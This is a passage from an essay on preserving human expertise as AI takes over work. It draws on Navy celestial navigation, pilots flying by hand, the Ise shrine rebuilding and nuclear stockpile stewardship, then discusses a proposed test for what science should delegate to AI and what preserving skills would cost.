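### Practice kept up on purpose

A navigator can work out a ship's position with a sextant, which measures the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star. The US Navy gradually stopped teaching this as satellite navigation (GPS) took over. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Navy's university training programme dropped the subject in 2000 and the Naval Academy in 2006. NPR's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* reports that the Navy wanted the teaching time for its new electronic charts. The Navy changed its mind partly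 because an enemy could jam GPS or shoot down the satellites. The Academy resumed teaching in 2015, with three hours on the subject in one course. The gap lasted only nine years, so many people who had learned the skill earlier could still teach it.

The Navy has tested celestial navigation at least once under realistic conditions. In February 2022, the USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California while its navigators used only sextants, paper charts and hand calculation. O'Donnell and Chlaupek, who led the navigation, describe the voyage in *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation* (2025). The ship strayed five nautical miles from its planned track on the first day and then stayed within two. The navigators routinely went 12 hours at night without a new position, and twice clouds made them wait more than 15. At the ship's speed, a one-degree steering error over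 12 hours would put it more than three nautical miles off track.

During the test, O'Donnell and Chlaupek each spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge, and the calculations alone took three to four hours a day. The U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* adds that the crew had practised on two earlier ocean crossings. Sailors in another room followed the ship on GPS, with orders to intervene if it strayed ten miles. The voyage therefore shows what a well-prepared crew with two experts can do, but it isn't evidence that an ordinary ship could do the same if its GPS suddenly failed.

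Ordinary ships seem to practise much less. Since 2015, Navy rules have required every ship to complete a celestial navigation exercise each day. O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students on the Navy's course for navigators whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half said yes. Most admitted that the exercise was the first thing they gave up when they had administrative work. The Navy has since lengthened the course from five weeks to seven and ordered all ships to practise on ocean crossings, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*.

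A certificate earned years earlier is poor evidence of a working skill. In *An Exploratory Study to Measure Sextant Technical Skills*, Leclerc and Obeng tested 34 merchant sailors who had all learned to use a sextant at college. Only one could match all nine labelled parts in a picture to their names. Ten wrote nothing when asked about the instrument's common errors, and all 34 declined to adjust a real sextant. Declining doesn't prove that they couldn't do it, and some may have struggled with the language of the test.

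People who said they used a sextant more often did no better than those who said they used one less. Leclerc and Obeng suggest that using it too much may harm retention, but their data cannot show this because only one person used it weekly. It seems more likely that some people practised badly or overstated how much they practised, explanations that Leclerc and Obeng also consider.

Airlines have a similar problem with flying by hand. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert from the American aviation regulator, lists manoeuvres the agency had added to airlines' required training. One is flying by hand when the airspeed readings are unreliable, the hardest test Casner and colleagues set their pilots. On ordinary flights, however, hand-flying is largely voluntary. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is not binding, asks airlines to encourage pilots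 to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand occasionally. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The simulations by Park and colleagues, in which people did 20% of tasks without AI, do not provide such evidence.

It is unclear whether advising pilots to fly by hand more often changes what they do. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA could not tell how often pilots flew by hand, or whether similar advice in 2013 had made any difference. Pilots also have reasons to leave the autopilot on. In a survey described in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots avoided hand-flying because they did not want to set off alerts in the systems that monitor flight data. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading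 to airline industry complacency* cites a 2019 industry survey in which only 36% of pilots said their airline's policy supported hand-flying without restrictions.

More practice probably helps. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand, and accuracy differed significantly between groups with different levels of practice and training. The groups also differed in rank and in the length of their usual flights, so practice may not explain the whole difference. Testing is also difficult because pilots know the standard exercises in advance. The FAA points out that a pilot can do well on these without being good at anything else, and suggests surprise exercises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance.

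Carpenters have rebuilt the main wooden buildings of the Ise shrine in Japan about every 20 years since 690. The most recent rebuilding, in 2013, cost more than 50 billion yen (then about half a billion dollars). The new buildings go up on a plot beside the old ones, so the carpenters can check their work against them. Other craftspeople remake more than a thousand sacred objects each time, including textiles and swords. The 20-year interval suits the length of a career. Someone who helps at 20 can lead the work at 40 and advise at 60, whereas with an interval of 50 years hardly anyone would do it twice.

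Japan's Ise Shrine is traditionally rebuilt every 20 years. Civil wars interrupted the rebuilding for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries before it resumed. This is encouraging, but Japanese carpenters had kept building other shrines and temples in the meantime, so they had lost much less knowledge than a society that gave up carpentry. They also may not have recovered every detail of the earlier buildings. A country could copy the idea by having people design and build one power station without AI every 20 years. Its toolmakers and suppliers would also have to be able to work without AI, or the project would test only the last step.

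### Weapons designers who have never seen a test

The United States has tried to preserve expertise in nuclear weapons since it stopped test explosions in 1992. The anthropologist Laura McNamara studied how the end of testing affected the Los Alamos laboratory. *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002) explains that designing and testing a device could take several years, and that beginners learned by working on it with experienced staff. A successful explosion also showed everyone that the designers knew what they were doing.

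A new programme, stockpile stewardship, replaced nuclear tests in 1995. Staff must certify every year that the weapons would work. To do this, they use computer simulations, data from old tests, inspections of ageing parts, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The programme costs billions of dollars a year, although much of that pays for maintaining the weapons rather than staff skills.

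Some of the programme's sharpest critics worked at the laboratory. One senior designer told McNamara that designers had proved themselves in weapons tests, as lawyers do in the bar exam and doctors do in medical boards. He called the yearly certification a paper exercise and asked who would certify the experts' replacements. Another staff member said that they had become "assessors" rather than designers.

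The problem has probably grown in the more than twenty years since that criticism was made. A designer who was 30 when testing stopped is now 64, so very few working designers can have taken part in a test. Their skill can't be fully checked without a nuclear explosion, and the purpose of the programme is to avoid one.

Designers can still find out that they were wrong about other things. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that the government built partly for this programme, was supposed to make a fuel pellet release more fusion energy than the laser delivered. Simulations had suggested that this would work by 2012, but the team needed another ten years to succeed. This shows that experts can learn a great deal without exploding a weapon, but can also trust their simulations too much. Success with the laser doesn't establish that the same people could design a reliable weapon,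 because a warhead is different from a fuel pellet.

Stewardship has preserved working laboratories and a community of experts, but it has preserved the skill of judging old designs better than the skill of creating new ones. It also did not protect every trade. The United States still had its weapons designers when it found that nobody could make Fogbank. Engineers who spent thirty years reviewing machines' designs for power stations might similarly become good assessors without ever having designed anything that had to work.

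### What archives can and cannot preserve

Records are much cheaper to keep than experts. In 2020, GitHub stored a copy of its users' public code on 186 reels of film in a disused coal mine on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen. The company intends the film to last a thousand years. Most of the film holds code in a compressed, machine-readable form, but each reel begins with a guide that people can read. GitHub planned to add works on how to build computers and write software, to help readers who had lost both.

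An archive of this kind protects code well against fire, war and careless deletion, but it does not by itself preserve people's ability to use the code. Someone would need a scanner, a working computer and years of study to get much from it. The programs also record what programmers decided, but often not why, or which alternatives they tried and rejected.

Records also cannot preserve what nobody knew, such as Fogbank's need for an impurity. Heidari and Mohseni count understanding as durable only if each new generation of researchers acquires it, even if the results are archived.

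Better archives would include failed attempts, samples, measuring instruments and films of people at work. Machines could help by recording every step of a process, including steps that people would not think to mention. The best way to find the remaining gaps would be to ask capable people from another field to rebuild something from the archive without outside help. The Nth Country Experiment did this for a nuclear bomb, but only as a design on paper. Repeating the test with a water pump or a vaccine that the team had to make would be safer and more informative. The archivists could then add whatever the team could not work out, while someone who knew the answer was still alive.

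### A test for what to delegate

The programmes so far try to save a skill after its ordinary use has declined. Heidari and Mohseni would prefer scientists to decide before they hand over a task. They propose two conditions:

1. Human understanding: the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so in future.
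2. Human direction: people who can be held responsible must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes.

They assume that AI is better than people at research, so the test does not depend on machines making mistakes.

A team reviewing all the evidence on a heart drug might have to search 8,000 abstracts for about 60 relevant trials, then work out what those trials show together. Heidari and Mohseni would let AI do the search, because in a field with well-organised literature the understanding comes mainly from the second step. The team can check a sample of the abstracts the AI rejects, and its members still choose the question and are responsible for the conclusion. Beginners would do some searching themselves until they were competent, to preserve the skill.

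If the team also asked the AI what the 60 trials meant and published its answer, the task would meet neither condition. The researchers could repeat the conclusion but might not be able to defend it if a critic asked why two large trials disagreed. They would also have let the AI decide whether a lower risk of heart attack was worth a higher risk of bleeding, a judgment that patients and doctors should make. The researchers could still use AI to suggest other readings of the data, preferably after forming their own.

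This distinction works for a single project but is harder to apply to a whole field, because the test does not specify how many people must keep a skill or how often they must use it. One team can stop doing something by hand without harm if a hundred others continue, but all of them may reason the same way and stop too.

Heidari and Mohseni also propose several ways to make the test work in practice. A paper reporting a result that AI found would state whether anyone could explain why the result holds. Later papers that relied on an unexplained result would have to say so. The paper on the de Bruijn–Newman constant already came close to doing this.

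Universities would also examine researchers without letting them use AI. A university cannot see whether a student used AI at home, but examiners can ask the student to defend a method aloud, analyse data in front of them, or criticise an unfamiliar paper. Until they were competent, beginners would do the skill-building parts of research themselves. Funders would pay people to explain AI's results, treat mentoring time as a proper research cost, and ask applicants how their team would keep its understanding.

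The examinations are the strongest of these proposals, because they test what a person can do and universities already know how to run them. Labels are easy to add, but an author can sincerely believe that a result makes sense and be wrong. Nobody has yet tried the whole scheme, and AI companies would not have to follow it. Heidari and Mohseni disclose that the wording of their two conditions came from suggestions by Claude, which Heidari adopted with minor changes. Their test allows this because both of them answer for the argument.

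### AI as teacher and explainer

AI might also help rebuild the knowledge that its use erodes. But the guided tutor in the Turkish experiment only avoided harming students' learning, and results from short school lessons are weak evidence of whether AI could train someone to run a chemical plant.

A convincing trial would randomly assign apprentices to learn a whole trade from AI or from experienced workers. After a year or two, examiners would take the AI away and have everyone repair real equipment with unfamiliar faults. Each apprentice would then teach a beginner, also without AI. If the AI-taught apprentices could repair the equipment but their pupils could not, society would still depend on AI to train each new generation.

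AI's explanations of its own discoveries need a different test, because a fluent explanation can make people feel they understand a discovery when they understand little of it. Researchers could give specialists a new proof or drug design and randomly choose half of them to also receive the AI's explanation. Without using AI, all the specialists would then reconstruct the main argument, apply the idea to a new problem, and look for an error the researchers had planted in an altered version. If the explanation works, those who received it should do better on all three tasks, especially finding the error. If they were more confident but did no better, the explanation would have left them worse off.

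Researchers could run both trials before a society loses its knowledge. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves have already taken part in a small and much looser version of the second.

### If slower research costs lives

The most serious objection to human-led research is that people may die waiting for its results. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, and AI working alone would find a cure two years sooner than a team led by people. Insisting on the team would lead to 200,000 more deaths.

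Heidari and Mohseni reply that they want to control which findings count as understood, not which treatments doctors may use. AI could propose a drug, and doctors could prescribe it as soon as trials showed that it worked. They also argue that using what nobody understands makes harm harder to foresee and correct, and that in the extreme case, human survival depends on being able to rebuild vital systems. For urgent research, they would let AI do the investigation and interpretation alone, with people still choosing the goals, if the stakes were exceptional, the people affected or their representatives had decided this democratically, the researchers disclosed it, and explaining the results later took priority.

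The first reply removes much of the problem, because a society need not withhold a cure until somebody can explain it. But it doesn't help if the delay comes during the research, before there is a cure. The exception is meant for that case, but its limits are hard to set. Cancer kills about ten million people a year worldwide. If that counts as exceptional, so does much of medical research, and the exception could become the normal way of working. Otherwise, somebody has to explain to patients why cancer doesn't qualify.

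Heidari and Mohseni admit that their replies do not remove all of the harm, but they do not say how much harm would be too much. The answer depends on figures that nobody knows. Suppose, for example, that a failure of the machines would kill 50 million people, and that people who had kept up their research skills could save half of them. Counting only lives, a delay that caused 200,000 deaths would be worth accepting to preserve those skills if the chance of such a failure were above 0.8%. If preserving them took a hundred such delays, the chance would have to be above 80%.

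A separate group of people could learn to do the work without AI while AI searched for cures at full speed, which would avoid most of this conflict. The Navy similarly preserves celestial navigation without switching off GPS on every ship. Training this group would take money and talent but need not delay any treatment, unlike a policy of deliberately making AI's advice less accurate. However, people whose work never matters may not become very good at it, as the designers at Los Alamos feared. They would need hard problems with known answers, or real projects where speed was less important.

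### Who would pay, and what to keep first

A company that trains people to work without its machines pays for the training itself, but everyone benefits in an emergency. Competition will tend to eliminate this training unless customers, insurers or governments require it. The Navy and the weapons laboratories can maintain unprofitable skills because taxpayers fund them. For water, power and medicine, a government could require operators to hold regular drills without AI as a condition of their licences, which would spread the cost across everyone who uses the service. The government would have to pay directly for skills that no operator needs, such as designing a new kind of turbine.

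Keeping enough human specialists might be affordable. Henrich's formula gives a threshold of about 600 learners for a fairly difficult skill. If a country of 50 million kept 600 people practising each of 200 vital specialities, at $150,000 a year each, it would spend $18 billion a year, or $360 per inhabitant. Laboratories and equipment would add to this, perhaps a great deal. Nobody has measured how many people a modern speciality needs. A small country could not keep every speciality, but several countries could divide them up if they trusted one another to help in a crisis.

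People would still have to set priorities. Heidari and Mohseni would first explain findings whose failure would cause serious harm or be hard to reverse, findings on which many others depend, and findings that affect what people decide to pursue. The same priorities make sense for practical skills, but it also matters how long people could manage without a skill while they relearned it. A city with a month's supply of water-treatment chemicals must keep trained operators if training a new one takes a year. Records may be enough for a telescope factory, because people can wait ten years for a new telescope.

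Skills that help people recover other skills should also get priority, even if they save no lives directly. These include toolmaking, basic chemistry, measurement, teaching and the ability to check a machine's results independently. A society with a limited budget could let human expertise in designing its most advanced turbines lapse and keep people who can run a simpler power station by hand, along with the toolmakers and teachers that new turbine designers would one day need to learn from.
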